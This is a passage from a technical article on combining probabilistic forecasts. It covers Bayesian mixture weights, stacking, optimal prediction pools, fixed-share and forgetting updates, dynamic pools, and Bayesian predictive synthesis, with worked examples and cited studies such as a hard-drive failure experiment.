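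Several sets of shares can tie for best. If a forecaster C copies B, the posterior settles on 60% for A and 40% for B and C together, but the split of that 40% between B and C depends only on the prior, however many outcomes there are.

The example is also unusually favourable because its best mixture is exactly right. In real pools, even the best mixture is usually wrong. If the forecasters say 60% and 80%, no mixture can give 50%. Mixtures can be wrong in many more ways when the quantity is continuous. In one of Matano and Irie's examples, two thirds of the outcomes are positive and those vary more widely than the negative ones, but both forecasters give normal distributions centred on zero. Every mixture of the two is symmetric about zero, so none can be right. The best mixture has an expected log score of −1.958, while the true density's works out at −1.824. Learning the shares perfectly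 would still leave that gap of 0.13 nats per outcome. Closing it requires changing the forecasts or letting the weights depend on the outcome.

### When one forecaster should have all the weight

The best mixture can still put all its weight on one forecaster. To test for this, it is enough to check small shifts of weight away from that forecaster. Geweke and Amisano note that the log score is a concave function of the weights, so if no small change improves the expected score, no large change does either.

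Give all the weight to forecaster $i$, then move a small share $\varepsilon$ to a rival $j$. The pool's probability for an outcome changes from $p_i$ to $(1-\varepsilon)p_i+\varepsilon p_j$, and the expected log score changes by approximately

$$\varepsilon\left(E_q\!\left[\frac{p_j(Y)}{p_i(Y)}\right]-1\right).$$

Giving forecaster $i$ all the weight is therefore optimal only if the expected ratio is at most one for every rival. Because of concavity, this condition is also sufficient.

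With B as the rival, A's ratio is 0.8/0.3 on days with an event and 0.2/0.7 on days without one. The two kinds of day are equally likely, so A's expected ratio is 1.48. B's is 1.94. Both forecasters fail the test, B by more, so the best pool keeps both.

Now suppose that the forecasters say 60% and 80%. For the one who says 60%, the expected ratio is 0.5 × 0.8/0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2/0.4 = 0.92. That forecaster gets all the weight, so the posterior will concentrate on one forecaster, as it does in BMA.

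For fixed forecasts of a yes-or-no event, whether mixing helps depends only on which side of the true probability each forecast falls. If the true probability lies strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts, some mixture beats any wrong forecaster alone. If everyone errs in the same direction, the forecaster nearest the true probability gets all the weight. In Yang and Zhu's coin example, BMA became overconfident because the forecasters were wrong in opposite directions, which is exactly the kind of disagreement a mixture can use.

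A forecaster who has the true model always passes the ratio test. The expected ratio is then $\sum_y q(y)\,p_j(y)/q(y)$, which cannot exceed one because a rival's probabilities sum to one. In an M-closed problem, the mixture and BMA therefore lead to the same forecast in the long run. They can differ when no forecaster has the true model, because BMA uses a weaker condition, requiring only that the expected *logarithm* of the ratio be negative. For A against B, the expected logarithm is −0.136, so A wins under BMA despite failing the ratio test.

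The ratio of another forecaster's probability to the leader's can be very large for outcomes the leader thought nearly impossible. Suppose an event happens 1% of the time, and the leader says 0.1% while another forecaster says 20%. The leader is much closer to the truth, with a KL divergence of 0.014 nats against 0.181. But the expected ratio is 2.8, and the best pool gives the worse forecaster a share of 4.5%, which brings the pool's forecast to exactly 1%. Dropping forecasters because their average scores are poor can therefore make a pool worse.

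### Prediction pools and stacking

Many analysts skip the prior and choose the weights that would have given the linear pool the highest total log score so far. Hall and Mitchell proposed this in economics in 2007, and Geweke and Amisano worked out the theory of what they call optimal prediction pools. With a flat Dirichlet prior, the posterior density is proportional to the likelihood, so the posterior peaks at the optimized weights.

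The peak can be far from the mean. The event happened on one of the three days in the table, and the weights that match this frequency are 93% on A and 7% on B, whereas the posterior mean put 60% on A. When the record is short, optimization often produces a corner solution, in which one forecaster gets all the weight. This happens after ten days if the event has occurred at most three times or at least eight, which has a 23% chance. After 50 days the chance of a corner solution is 0.3%. *Practical considerations for optimal weights in density forecast combination* (2013) recommends setting aside an additional training period for the weights, because this makes corner solutions less likely.

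Geweke and Amisano showed that the best pool of false models usually includes several of them. When they combined six models of returns on the S&P 500, models that were clearly inferior by the usual scores had positive weights. They also showed that a model with positive weight in a pool can lose all of it when the analyst removes another model. A forecaster's weight therefore depends on who else is in the pool, and doesn't measure the forecaster's quality alone. For example, someone who says 80% should get 40% of the weight when pooled with A, but none when pooled with someone who says 60%.

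Matano and Irie compared optimized weights with equal weights on simulated data. In one scenario, half of the outcomes came from the centre of a narrow normal distribution and half from the tails of a wide one, and the forecasters gave the two full distributions. In the other, the outcomes came from the lopsided distribution described above, and the forecasters' centres were also wrong. Each pool included a third, very spread-out distribution as a fallback. The table gives average log scores on 10,000 new outcomes.

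| Scenario | Weights | 10 outcomes to learn from | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre and tails | Equal | −2.651 | −2.644 | −2.645 |
| Centre and tails | Optimized | −2.500 | −2.486 | −2.499 |
| Lopsided | Equal | −2.224 | −2.206 | −2.191 |
| Lopsided | Optimized | −2.209 | −2.097 | −2.069 |

In the lopsided scenario, optimizing the weights on ten outcomes gained only 0.01 nats per outcome over equal weights, compared with 0.12 after 1,000. In the centre-and-tails scenario, ten outcomes were enough for nearly the whole gain. Equal weighting is a weak baseline here, though, because it gives a third of the weight to a fallback that was never meant to be a good forecast. With ten outcomes in the centre-and-tails scenario, the optimized linear pool also beat all the more flexible methods in the study, but by 1,000 outcomes several of them were ahead of it.

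*Stacking* applies the same idea to statistical models fitted to the data. A fitted model has already used the outcomes, so scoring it on them would favour models that fit noise. Stacking instead scores each outcome $y_i$ with a version of the model fitted to all the others, written $y_{-i}$:

$$\max_w\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_k w_k\,p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k).$$

Stacking began with Wolpert in 1992 as a way to average point predictions, and Yao and colleagues extended it to whole distributions. For outcomes that arrive in order, they replace the leave-one-out forecast with one that uses only earlier data. If people publish their forecasts before the outcome, there is nothing to leave out, and stacking is the same as an optimal prediction pool.

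Yao and colleagues illustrate the contrast with BMA using outcomes from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidates have the same standard deviation and integer means from 1 to 8. BMA converges on the candidate with mean 3, which loses 0.08 nats per outcome relative to the truth. That candidate fails the single-forecaster test against the candidate with mean 4, with an expected ratio of 1.49. The best mixture puts about 62% of the weight on mean 3 and 38% on mean 4, and loses roughly 0.01 nats per outcome. Across 500 simulations, stacking had a higher average log score than BMA except when the sample was extremely small.

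They then held the sample at 15 outcomes and added more and more copies of the candidate with mean 4. Each copy brought its own prior weight, so BMA shifted towards that candidate and predicted worse. Stacking's forecast didn't change, apart from numerical noise, because the copies added no new mixtures to choose from. The Bayesian mixture falls between the two, because copies can't change the best mixture but do change the prior when each forecaster has a fixed parameter. This difference matters in practice for a survey in which many respondents repeat the same published estimate.

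Yao and colleagues fitted eight models to records of 3,020 households in Bangladesh whose wells contained unsafe levels of arsenic, modelling which households switched to a safe well. One fairly flexible model got most of the stacking weight, and the most complicated one got very little. The simplest model got 9%, although it was a special case of the flexible model. The flexible model had an implausible wiggle for households very close to a safe well, and mixing in the simplest model partly smoothed it out.

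Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, connect the optimization to Bayesian decision theory. They prove that the average leave-one-out loss approaches the posterior expected loss for a new outcome as data accumulate, so the stacking weights also minimize that expected loss in the limit. The proof covers squared, absolute and logarithmic loss, but only in M-complete problems. Le and Clarke reserve "M-open" for problems where nobody can conceive of a true model, and in those problems the convergence is undefined.

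Yao and colleagues also question whether the weights should sum to one. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two unrelated effects, and each model captures one of them. The best point prediction adds the models together, but weights that sum to one can only average them, so with equal weights the prediction is half the size it should be. They keep the constraint because a pool of distributions must itself be a distribution.

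According to Yao, a model's stacking weight is approximately the probability that it will be the best of the group on a given outcome, provided the models' forecasts are far enough apart. With forecasts of 1% and 99% and a true probability of 50%, each forecaster is best half the time and should get half the weight. The approximation is rougher for A and B, since A is best on half of the days but should get 60% of the weight.

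Yao adds that a model keeps some weight as long as it beats all the others somewhere, however badly it does elsewhere. This claim is too strong without the condition on distance. The forecaster who says 80% gets no weight, despite beating the one who says 60% every time the event happens.

Small samples are stacking's main weakness because they make the leave-one-out scores noisy. Yao and colleagues found these scores poor when a model had fewer than five observations per parameter. They still preferred stacking to a full Bayesian mixture model, which did worse in a simulation with 4 to 50 observations and took about 30 times as long to run. However, that mixture model had to estimate every candidate's internal parameters along with the weights. The Dirichlet mixture described here takes the forecasts as fixed and estimates only the weights, so the comparison is weak evidence about how well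 it performs.

### Keeping up with the best mixture in hindsight

Bayesian mixing also has a guarantee, drawn from investment theory, that requires no assumptions about the outcomes. If an investor divides money among several stocks and restores the same split every day, their wealth is multiplied daily by a weighted average of the stocks' growth factors. If we replace the growth factors with the forecasters' probabilities for the actual outcome, the investor's wealth becomes the product of the linear pool's probabilities.

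Thomas Cover's *universal portfolio*, from 1991, spreads the initial money over all possible splits and leaves each part to grow. Splits that do well hold a growing part of the total, just as mixture weights that predict well gain posterior probability. In forecasting terms, Neyman and Roughgarden explain in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), Cover's result is that the method's average *regret* under the log score, or shortfall relative to the best fixed weights in hindsight, approaches zero. They also report that Vovk and Watkins proved in 1998 that an investor who pools experts' recommendations can have regret that grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes.

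A short argument gives the logarithm for the Bayesian mixture with a flat prior. As with BMA, the product of its successive forecasts equals a prior average, this time over all sets of shares:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_{\text{mix},t}(y_t)=\int p(w)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_i w_i\,p_{i,t}(y_t)\Big)\,dw.$$

Let $w^*$ be the best shares in hindsight, and consider every set of shares of the form $(1-\varepsilon)w^*+\varepsilon v$, where $v$ can be anything. Each of these pools gives every outcome at least $1-\varepsilon$ times the probability that the best pool gave it. Together they make up a fraction $\varepsilon^{N-1}$ of all possible shares. Setting $\varepsilon=1/(T+1)$ keeps the total loss from the factor $1-\varepsilon$ below 1 nat, so

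$$S_{\text{mix}}\;\ge\;S_{w^*}-(N-1)\log(T+1)-1.$$

For A and B over 1,000 days, the mixture's shortfall is at most 7.9 nats and typically about 2.5. BMA loses around 87 nats relative to the truth over the same period because its forecasts converge to A's. However, the mixture has more to estimate, which is a disadvantage if a single forecaster is best. In that case, BMA can fall at most 0.69 nats behind that forecaster, while the mixture's limit is still 7.9.

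No such guarantee exists for the weights of a logarithmic pool unless one restricts the forecasts. Neyman and Roughgarden give a counterexample. Suppose the pool gives half its weight to a forecaster who assigns an event probability $e^{-100}$ and half to one who assigns it 50%. If the event happens, the logarithmic pool loses about 50 nats, while a linear pool with the same weights loses 1.4. If the second forecaster is perfect from then on, the logarithmic pool can never make up the difference.

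They solve this by assuming that the forecasters are calibrated, so that extreme probabilities are rarely wrong. An adversary may still choose how the forecasts relate to each other and to the outcome. The algorithm must set the weights before it receives the forecasts, because otherwise it could reproduce some other pooling rule. It then adjusts the weights in small steps, according to how the loss would have changed with them. Its expected regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$ relative to the best fixed logarithmic pool.

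The logarithmic pool's regret bound grows as $\sqrt{T}\log T$, much faster than the linear pool's $\log T$. Going from 100 to 10,000 outcomes doubles $\log T$ but multiplies $\sqrt{T}\log T$ by 20. The average regret per outcome still goes to zero. The same rate holds without exact calibration, provided no forecaster understates an outcome's probability by more than a constant factor. A and B meet this weaker condition, and their best logarithmic pool gives A 62% of the weight, which again produces the true probability of 50%.

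### More forecasters than outcomes

None of these long-run results helps much with 1,000 forecasters and three outcomes. The regret bound is then about 1,400 nats, which is too large to be useful. The prior matters instead. In the formula for the posterior mean, the prior contributes $\alpha_0$ to the denominator and the data contribute $T$, so the prior average has a weight of $\alpha_0/(\alpha_0+T)$.

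Suppose 500 of the 1,000 forecasters say 30% every day, like A, and the other 500 say 80%, like B. The three days are the same as before. Every forecaster has the same Dirichlet parameter, and the table shows results for different values of the sum of all 1,000 parameters.

| Total of the Dirichlet parameters | Weight of the prior average | Share of the 30% group after three days | Forecast for day four |
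|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 50% | 55% |
| 10 | 77% | 53% | 54% |
| 2 | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 65% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 79% | 41% |
| Near 0 (BMA) | 0% | 82% | 39% |

The data are the same in every row. The first row uses a flat prior, with a parameter of 1 for each forecaster. This prior treats all sets of shares alike, and with so many forecasters, nearly all of those sets split the weight almost evenly between the two groups. The data would count as much as the prior only after roughly 1,000 outcomes. Even if all three outcomes certainly came from the same forecaster, that forecaster's mean share would be only 4/1,003, or 0.4%.

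With a parameter of 1/1,000 each, the total is 1 and the same person could reach a weight of 75%. Under this prior, a few people are likely to hold most of the weight, and each person is equally likely to be one of them. It suits a panel in which skill varies a lot. A large total makes more sense if the forecasters are about equally good, or if the available outcomes differ so much from the question of interest that three of them shouldn't change the weights much.

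Yao and colleagues suggest strong priors on the weights when there are many models, and point to one that Yun Yang and David Dunson proposed in 2014 for point forecasts. It sets each of the prior's parameters to $\alpha/N^{\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of forecasters. The parameters sum to $\alpha$ for any $N$ when $\gamma=1$, and their sum shrinks as $N$ grows when $\gamma$ is larger.

Optimizing the weights without a prior doesn't avoid the choice. The total log score depends only on the pool's probabilities for the outcomes that occurred, so with three outcomes there is always an optimal pool that uses at most three of the 1,000 forecasters. In this example, one member of each group is enough, with 93% of the weight on the forecaster who says 30%.

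## Slowing the update and letting weights recover

BMA counts every past outcome equally, so a forecaster who did badly early on can take a long time to regain weight after becoming the best in the pool.

Suppose a forecaster's weight has fallen to one in a million, and from now on the forecaster assigns each outcome that occurs twice the probability the leader does. Each outcome then doubles the ratio of the forecaster's weight to the leader's, so the two weights are equal after 20 outcomes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. If the forecaster assigns only 10% more probability than the leader, it takes 145 outcomes. For quarterly forecasts, that is 5 years and 36 years respectively.

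In the running example, B is that far behind A after about 100 days at the average rate. If the event's rate then rises from 50% to 70%, B gains 0.31 nats a day and needs 44 days to catch up. By the time B has nearly all the weight, the pool has lost 13.8 nats compared with following B from the day of the change. This is the natural logarithm of a million, so the loss is the same as the penalty for a forecaster who starts with a weight of one in a million.

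### Raising the likelihood to a power

The simplest way to slow the weights down is *tempering*, which raises each forecast probability to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1 before multiplying:

$$w_{i,t}=\frac{w_{i,t-1}\,p_{i,t}(y_t)^{\eta}}{\sum_j w_{j,t-1}\,p_{j,t}(y_t)^{\eta}}.$$

With $\eta=1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $\eta=0$ the weights never change. In between, the power multiplies all the accumulated evidence by $\eta$. With a power of 0.1, A's average lead after 500 days is 6.8 nats instead of 68. That is still odds of about 900 to 1, which give A 99.9% of the weight, and the lead keeps growing. A fixed power therefore only delays concentration. To prevent it, the power would have to keep shrinking at least as fast as one over the number of outcomes.

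A fixed power doesn't help B overtake A any sooner either. It shrinks A's lead and B's daily gains by the same factor, so if the rate changes after 500 days, B still needs 219 days to catch up. The transition is smoother, though, because B reaches 10% of the weight 71 days before catching up, compared with 7 days under the ordinary update.

Tempering is more useful when the update counts the same evidence several times. In the earlier example of ten-day weather spells, a power of 0.1 correctly makes each spell count once. Tempering also delays false certainty about which of two equally wrong forecasters is better. Without tempering, when the forecasts were 30% and 70%, one forecaster had over 95% of the weight after 100 days in 76% of histories. With a power of 0.1, the share of histories in which this happens takes about 10,000 days to reach 73%.

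Slowing the update also delays learning when one forecaster really is best. The limit on the pool's shortfall rises from $\log N$ to $(\log N)/\eta$, so for 1,000 forecasters and a power of $\eta = 0.1$ it is 69 nats instead of 6.9.

Grünwald and van Ommen choose the power from the data with an algorithm called SafeBayes, which they built to repair the regression failure described earlier, in which the posterior moved to larger and larger models. In their simplest simulation, a fair coin decides how each data point is generated. On heads, $x$ is a random number between −1 and 1 and $y$ is pure noise around zero. On tails, both are exactly zero. The best curve is the flat line $y=0$, which the simplest candidate contains. Yet with 100 points and polynomials of degree up to 50, ordinary Bayesian averaging overfitted and predicted badly, though it predicted very well when it used only the heads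 points. The tails points lie exactly on the right line, but they break the candidates' assumption that the noise has the same size everywhere.

SafeBayes tries a series of powers, starting at 1 and shrinking by a constant factor. For each power, it goes through the data in order, computes the weights from the earlier outcomes, and adds up the loss to expect from following one candidate picked at random with those weights:

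$$\sum_t\sum_i w_{i,t-1}\big(-\log p_{i,t}(y_t)\big).$$

It then selects the power with the lowest total. The pool's own loss takes the logarithm after averaging the probabilities. Grünwald and van Ommen found that minimizing this loss instead tends to select powers close to 1 and doesn't improve the predictions. The two losses differ substantially only when the weight is spread over candidates that disagree. SafeBayes therefore selects a small power only if the ordinary posterior has failed to concentrate. In the polynomial example it chose about 0.4 and predicted very well.

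SafeBayes is therefore a poor remedy for too much concentration. With A and B, its criterion rewards moving the weight to A quickly, so on average it favours the ordinary update. Grünwald and van Ommen also had a different aim, good predictions of $y$ under squared error, and they write that for anyone interested in log loss "standard Bayes is just fine". In the cases where standard Bayes failed, the average of many bad candidates had a better log score than the best single candidate but predicted poorly under squared error. They leave open how often such failures occur in real data.

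### Letting old outcomes fade

If the exponent goes on the old weight and not on the new likelihood, the effect is very different:

$$w_{i,t}\;\propto\;w_{i,t-1}^{\lambda}\;p_{i,t}(y_t).$$

The *forgetting factor* $\lambda$ is usually slightly below 1. It shrinks the log ratio every day before the new evidence comes in, so an outcome from $k$ days ago counts $\lambda^k$ times as much as today's. With $\lambda=0.99$, an outcome from 100 days ago counts 37% as much. All outcomes together count as much as $1/(1-\lambda)$ outcomes at full weight, and the average log ratio levels off at $\Delta/(1-\lambda)$, where $\Delta$ is A's average daily gain.

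The table applies this to A and B. The last column shows how many days B needs to catch up when the event's rate rises to 70%, if both forecasters gain at their average rates.

| Forgetting factor | Equivalent number of outcomes | A's average lead (nats) | Chance that B has more weight | Days for B to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (BMA after 500 days) | 500 | 68 | 0.3% | 219 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 13.6 | 4% | 36 |
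| 0.95 | 20 | 2.7 | 22% | 7 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 1.4 | 30% | 3 |

Forgetting stops the weights from converging to one forecaster, but they can still be extreme. With a forgetting factor of 0.99, the typical odds on A are about 800,000 to 1.

In 2010 Raftery, Kárný and Ettler, in *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging*, introduced forgetting as a shortcut. They wanted to let the correct model change over time, which would normally require a probability for moving from each model to each other one. With $N$ models that is $N^2$ numbers, and nobody had the information to set them. Their version also adds a small constant $c$ to every weight before the next forecast:

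$$w_{i,t\mid t-1}=\frac{w_{i,t-1}^{\lambda}+c}{\sum_j\big(w_{j,t-1}^{\lambda}+c\big)},\qquad c=\frac{0.001}{N}.$$

The constant is meant to keep one freak observation from reducing a model's weight to zero on a computer, but it has a large effect on extreme weights. With two forecasters, it keeps B's weight above about 0.05%, so B is never more than 7.6 nats behind at the start of a day. It also restores some weight to a forecaster who once gave zero probability to something that happened.

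Raftery and colleagues tested the method by predicting the thickness of metal strip leaving a rolling mill. They used 19,058 measurements, taken every 4 cm, each of which arrived 24 measurements late. Of three candidate models, one was clearly best. The weights moved to it quickly, and the pooled predictions were slightly better than those of the best physical model. With 17 candidates, the pool beat the best physical model in the unstable early stretch and roughly matched it afterwards. Forgetting barely hurt the predictions here, even though one model was best. But the models also re-estimated their own parameters with forgetting, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

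Forgetting does more harm when the best forecaster leads by a small margin, because the evidence never builds up. In the long run, a forgetting factor of $\lambda$ makes the weights favour the better forecaster as reliably as a comparison over $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$ independent outcomes would, or 199 outcomes when $\lambda = 0.99$. BMA took about 32,000 days to tell a forecaster who says 31% from one who says 70%. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the better of the two has the larger weight only 56% of the time, however long the record is. The starting weights also fade, so any good reason for trusting one forecaster more at the outset eventually stops affecting the weights.

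### Giving a little weight back every day

Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's *fixed-share* rule, from 1995, starts with the ordinary Bayesian update and then redistributes a small fraction $\omega$ of the total weight equally:

$$v_{i,t}=\frac{w_{i,t-1}\,p_{i,t}(y_t)}{\sum_j w_{j,t-1}\,p_{j,t}(y_t)},\qquad w_{i,t}=(1-\omega)\,v_{i,t}+\frac{\omega}{N}.$$

(In the original, each forecaster gives weight only to the others, which is the same rule with a slightly different $\omega$.) *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) notes that setting $\omega$ to 0 gives BMA and setting it to 1 gives a fixed mixture.

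In the example of the drawer with two coins, someone usually tosses the same coin as yesterday, but on a fraction $\omega$ of mornings puts it back and picks again at random. A weight is then the probability that a forecaster is right *today*. B might be right tomorrow however well A has done, so B's weight can't fall below $\omega/N$.

With two forecasters and $\omega=0.01$, the minimum weight is 0.5%. B can take the lead from there after five events in a row, compared with 15 under BMA from a weight of one in a million. At the average rate of gain after the change to 70%, B takes the lead in about 13 days. The minimum is lower in a larger pool. It is one in 100,000 with 1,000 forecasters and the same $\omega$, so each forecaster can still fall 11.5 nats behind.

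In *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010), the rule has to match the total score obtained by splitting the record into segments and choosing a forecaster for each with hindsight. This is harder than matching the best single forecaster, because nobody knows in advance where the segments begin or who will be best in each. The rule needs only one pass through the outcomes, and its computing time is proportional to the number of forecasters.

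The guarantee follows from the coin story. The product of the rule's forecasts is an average over every possible sequence of forecasters, weighted by the probability of that sequence. A sequence over $T$ days with $s$ switches has a probability of at least $\frac1N\left(\frac{\omega}{N}\right)^s(1-\omega)^{T-1-s}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$S_{\text{share}}\ge S_{\text{sequence}}-(s+1)\log N-s\log\frac1\omega-(T-1-s)\log\frac1{1-\omega}.$$

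Suppose the event's rate rises from 50% to 70% halfway through 1,000 days. With $\omega=1/999$, the rule's score is at most 9.3 nats below the score from following A for the first 500 days and B for the rest. BMA's score is typically about 69 nats below that same benchmark.

If one forecaster is best throughout, the last term is the extra loss from allowing for switches that never happen. It is close to $\omega$ nats a day, or up to 10 nats over 1,000 days with $\omega=0.01$. The best $\omega$ is the actual rate of switching, $s/(T-1)$, which is unknown in advance. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) shows that with the best $\omega$ and a fixed number of switches, the bound grows only with the logarithm of time, not in proportion to time as it seems to. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (2012) also proves a bound that holds for any sequence of losses,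 but the user has to tune $\omega$ to the amount of change expected.

### Tracking forecasts of hard-drive failures

Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, tried fixed share on forecasts of how many hard drives would fail. Backblaze, which stores data for customers, publishes daily records of its drives. The study covers 504,624 drives and 31,881 failures. Each forecaster is a statistical model of how failure risk depends on a drive's age, and most also account for its make.

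In the main experiment, 21 forecasters predicted how many drives of each model would fail in the next quarter, for 34 quarters. A second experiment had 31 forecasters and nine yearly rounds. One set of weights applied to the whole fleet. The table compares the total log scores with the total for the forecaster who turned out to be best overall.

| Rule | 34 quarters | 9 years |
|---|---|---|
| BMA ($\omega=0$) | −3 | −3 |
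| Fixed share, $\omega$ = 1 / number of rounds | +394 | +518 |
| Fixed share, $\omega=0.25$ | +415 | +522 |
| Fixed share, $\omega=0.5$ | +419 | +525 |
| Equal weights ($\omega=1$) | +402 | +527 |
| All weight on the past leader | −58 | −408 |
| Best sequence with three switches, in hindsight | +355 | +523 |
| Best forecaster in every round, in hindsight | +491 | +556 |

BMA finished 3 nats behind the best forecaster. The theory predicts a gap of 3.0 nats, the natural logarithm of 21, when one forecaster builds up a large lead. Fixed share did far better, and in the quarterly experiment it beat the best sequence with three switches. This is possible because fixed share mixes forecasters, while that sequence uses only one at a time.

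But equal weights gained 402 of the 419 nats, and in the yearly experiment they were the best setting. Amer and Long conclude that nearly all of the gain came from mixing the forecasts rather than from updating the weights. Nine different forecasters were best in at least one quarter, and the overall winner was best in only eight of the 34, but past scores were a poor guide to which one would be best next. A rule that always gave all the weight to the forecaster with the best record so far lost 58 nats over the quarters and 408 over the years.

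Updating helped more when Amer and Long kept separate weights for each drive model. Fixed share with $\omega=0.25$ then gained 1,886 nats over the quarters, compared with 1,725 for equal weights and 400 for BMA. But in the yearly experiment, the best setting beat equal weights by only 9 nats.

Mixing probably helped so much because the forecasters were overconfident. With separate weights for each drive model, the best forecaster's 95% intervals contained the actual number of failures 82% of the time in the quarterly experiment and 73% in the yearly one. Equal weights raised this to 91% and 90%. Averaging widens a forecast, which hurts if the forecasters are calibrated but helps if their ranges are too narrow. These results are therefore good evidence against letting the weights concentrate in a pool like this one, but weaker evidence about how quickly the weights should move. The study also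 left out most of the uncertainty in its more elaborate Bayesian models, which lowered their scores. Those models were used only in the yearly experiment.

### Shares that drift

Forgetting and fixed share both treat one forecaster as right at a time. When the event's rate stays at 50%, their weights swing between A and B, although the best mixture is a steady 60% A and 40% B. Estimating a mixing proportion avoids these swings, but the version in the previous section adapts slowly because it fits the average rate over the whole record. If the rate rises to 70% after 500 days, A's best share falls from 60% to 20%, but the estimated share is still about 40% another 500 days later.

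A *dynamic pool* lets the share itself follow a random process. For two forecasters, a simple version is

$$w_t=\Phi(x_t),\qquad x_t=\rho\,x_{t-1}+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\varepsilon_t,$$

where $w_t$ is one forecaster's share on day $t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. As before, $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function, which turns any value of $x_t$ into a share between 0 and 1. If $x_0$ is also standard normal, every share is equally likely on every day before any outcomes arrive.

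The persistence $\rho$ determines how fast the share can change. At $\rho=1$ the share is constant, and the method is the Bayesian mixture with a flat prior. At $\rho=0$ each day's share is unrelated to the last, so past outcomes have no effect and the forecast always uses equal weights. Values in between give recent outcomes more influence than older ones. The posterior has no simple formula, so analysts usually approximate it with a particle filter, which tracks many sampled values of the share.

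For any $\rho$ below 1, the weights can't settle permanently on one forecaster or on any fixed mixture. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.9 and one forecaster's share today is known to be exactly 99%. The pool gives that forecaster only 97% of the weight tomorrow, because the share may have drifted by then and tends to return towards one half. If one forecaster is in fact best, this makes the pool less accurate in every round.

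Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide (2016), in *Dynamic prediction pools*, used the method to combine two models of output growth and inflation from 1992 to 2011. Both were dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models, which derive the course of the economy from the decisions of households and firms. Only one included financial frictions, which make borrowing costly or limit it. That model forecast better than the other in periods of financial distress and worse in calm ones, and the researchers found strong evidence that the weights changed over time.

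According to *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, the dynamic pools reacted quickly to changes in the environment. In real time they outperformed equal weights, BMA, the best constant pool and dynamic model averaging. The setting helps to explain why moving weights did better here than in the drive-failure experiment. There were only two forecasters, they differed in one important respect, and economic theory gives a reason why a crisis should change which one is better. But two decades include few such crises, so the evidence comes from a small number of switches.

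There is less to learn about the weights when forecasters are similar. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* also describes a related 2013 method by Billio and colleagues that tracks how uncertain the weights are. They found that this uncertainty was substantial when the forecasters resembled each other.

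## Correcting forecasters for bias and shared errors

No set of weights can remove an error that every forecaster makes in the same direction. The mean of a linear pool is a weighted average of the forecasters' means, so it always lies between the lowest and highest of them. If those means are all too high, the pool's mean is too high as well.

Suppose inflation next quarter follows a normal distribution with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of one point. Forecasters F and G give distributions of the same shape, centred on 3% and 4%, and their errors are the same every quarter. Giving G any weight makes the pool worse, because the expected ratio of G's density to F's is only 0.37. The best pool is therefore F alone, which loses an average of 0.5 nats per outcome relative to the true distribution, however long the record gets. But F's bias is obvious from the record, and subtracting its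 average past error from its next forecast would soon reduce the loss to almost nothing.

Bayesian predictive synthesis (BPS) corrects for bias and shared errors as part of the pooling. It treats each forecast as data about the outcome, like a reading from a thermometer that may run hot, and uses past outcomes to estimate how to adjust it.

### From a forecast to a hidden value

To apply Bayes' rule directly to the forecasts, an analyst would need the probability of every possible set of forecasts given each possible outcome. This is rarely practical because each forecast is a whole distribution. Bayesian predictive synthesis (BPS) requires the analyst to specify much less.

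Masuda and Irie (2024), in *On the Proofs of the Predictive Synthesis Formula*, begin with one forecaster and one yes-or-no event. The analyst decides in advance how probable the event would be if the forecaster were certain that it would happen, and how probable if the forecaster were certain that it would not. Suppose her answers are 60% and 10%. If the forecaster then gives the event a probability $f$, hers is

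$$0.6f+0.1(1-f).$$

A forecast of 80% becomes 50%, which is the correction B needs in the running example, where B always forecasts 80% for an event that happens half the time.

The rule must be a straight line in $f$ for the analyst's probabilities to be consistent. Her probability before she hears the forecast must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold afterwards. She has specified only the average forecast she expects, so this condition must hold for every distribution of forecasts with that average, and only a straight line satisfies it.

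We can also read the formula as a two-step lottery. Draw a hidden value that is "yes" with probability $f$, then let the event happen with a probability of 60% or 10%, depending on the draw. The general formula does the same for any number of forecasters and for continuous quantities:

$$p(y\mid p_1,\dots,p_N)=\int \alpha(y\mid x_1,\dots,x_N)\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_i(x_i)\;dx_1\cdots dx_N.$$

Here $y$ is the outcome and $p_i$ is forecaster $i$'s distribution for it. Forecaster $i$'s hidden value, $x_i$, has the distribution $p_i$. The *synthesis function* $\alpha(y\mid x_1,\dots,x_N)$ is the distribution the analyst would hold for the outcome if each forecaster $i$ announced the value $x_i$ with certainty. The analyst can simulate the combined forecast by drawing one hidden value from each forecaster's distribution and then drawing the outcome from $\alpha$ given those values.

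Analysts used this formula for several years before Masuda and Irie noticed that nobody had published a proof for multiple forecasters, and supplied two. They also explain that the forecasters need not be independent, even though the hidden values are independent draws. The synthesis function represents any overlap between forecasters, and can give two similar ones little more combined weight than one.

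The linear pool is the special case in which the analyst picks forecaster $i$ with probability $w_i$ and copies that forecaster's hidden value. In symbols,

$$\alpha(y\mid x_1,\dots,x_N)=\sum_i w_i\,\delta_{x_i}(y),$$

where $\delta_{x_i}$ puts all its probability on the point $x_i$. The integral then reduces to $\sum_i w_i\,p_i(y)$. With model probabilities as the weights this is BMA, and with weights chosen for their past log score it is an optimal prediction pool. Both methods therefore assume that the hidden value of whichever forecaster the analyst picks needs no correction.

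### Correction by regression

McAlinn and West (2017), in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting*, use a regression as the synthesis function:

$$y_t=\theta_{0,t}+\sum_i\theta_{i,t}\,x_{i,t}+\nu_t,\qquad \nu_t\sim N(0,v_t).$$

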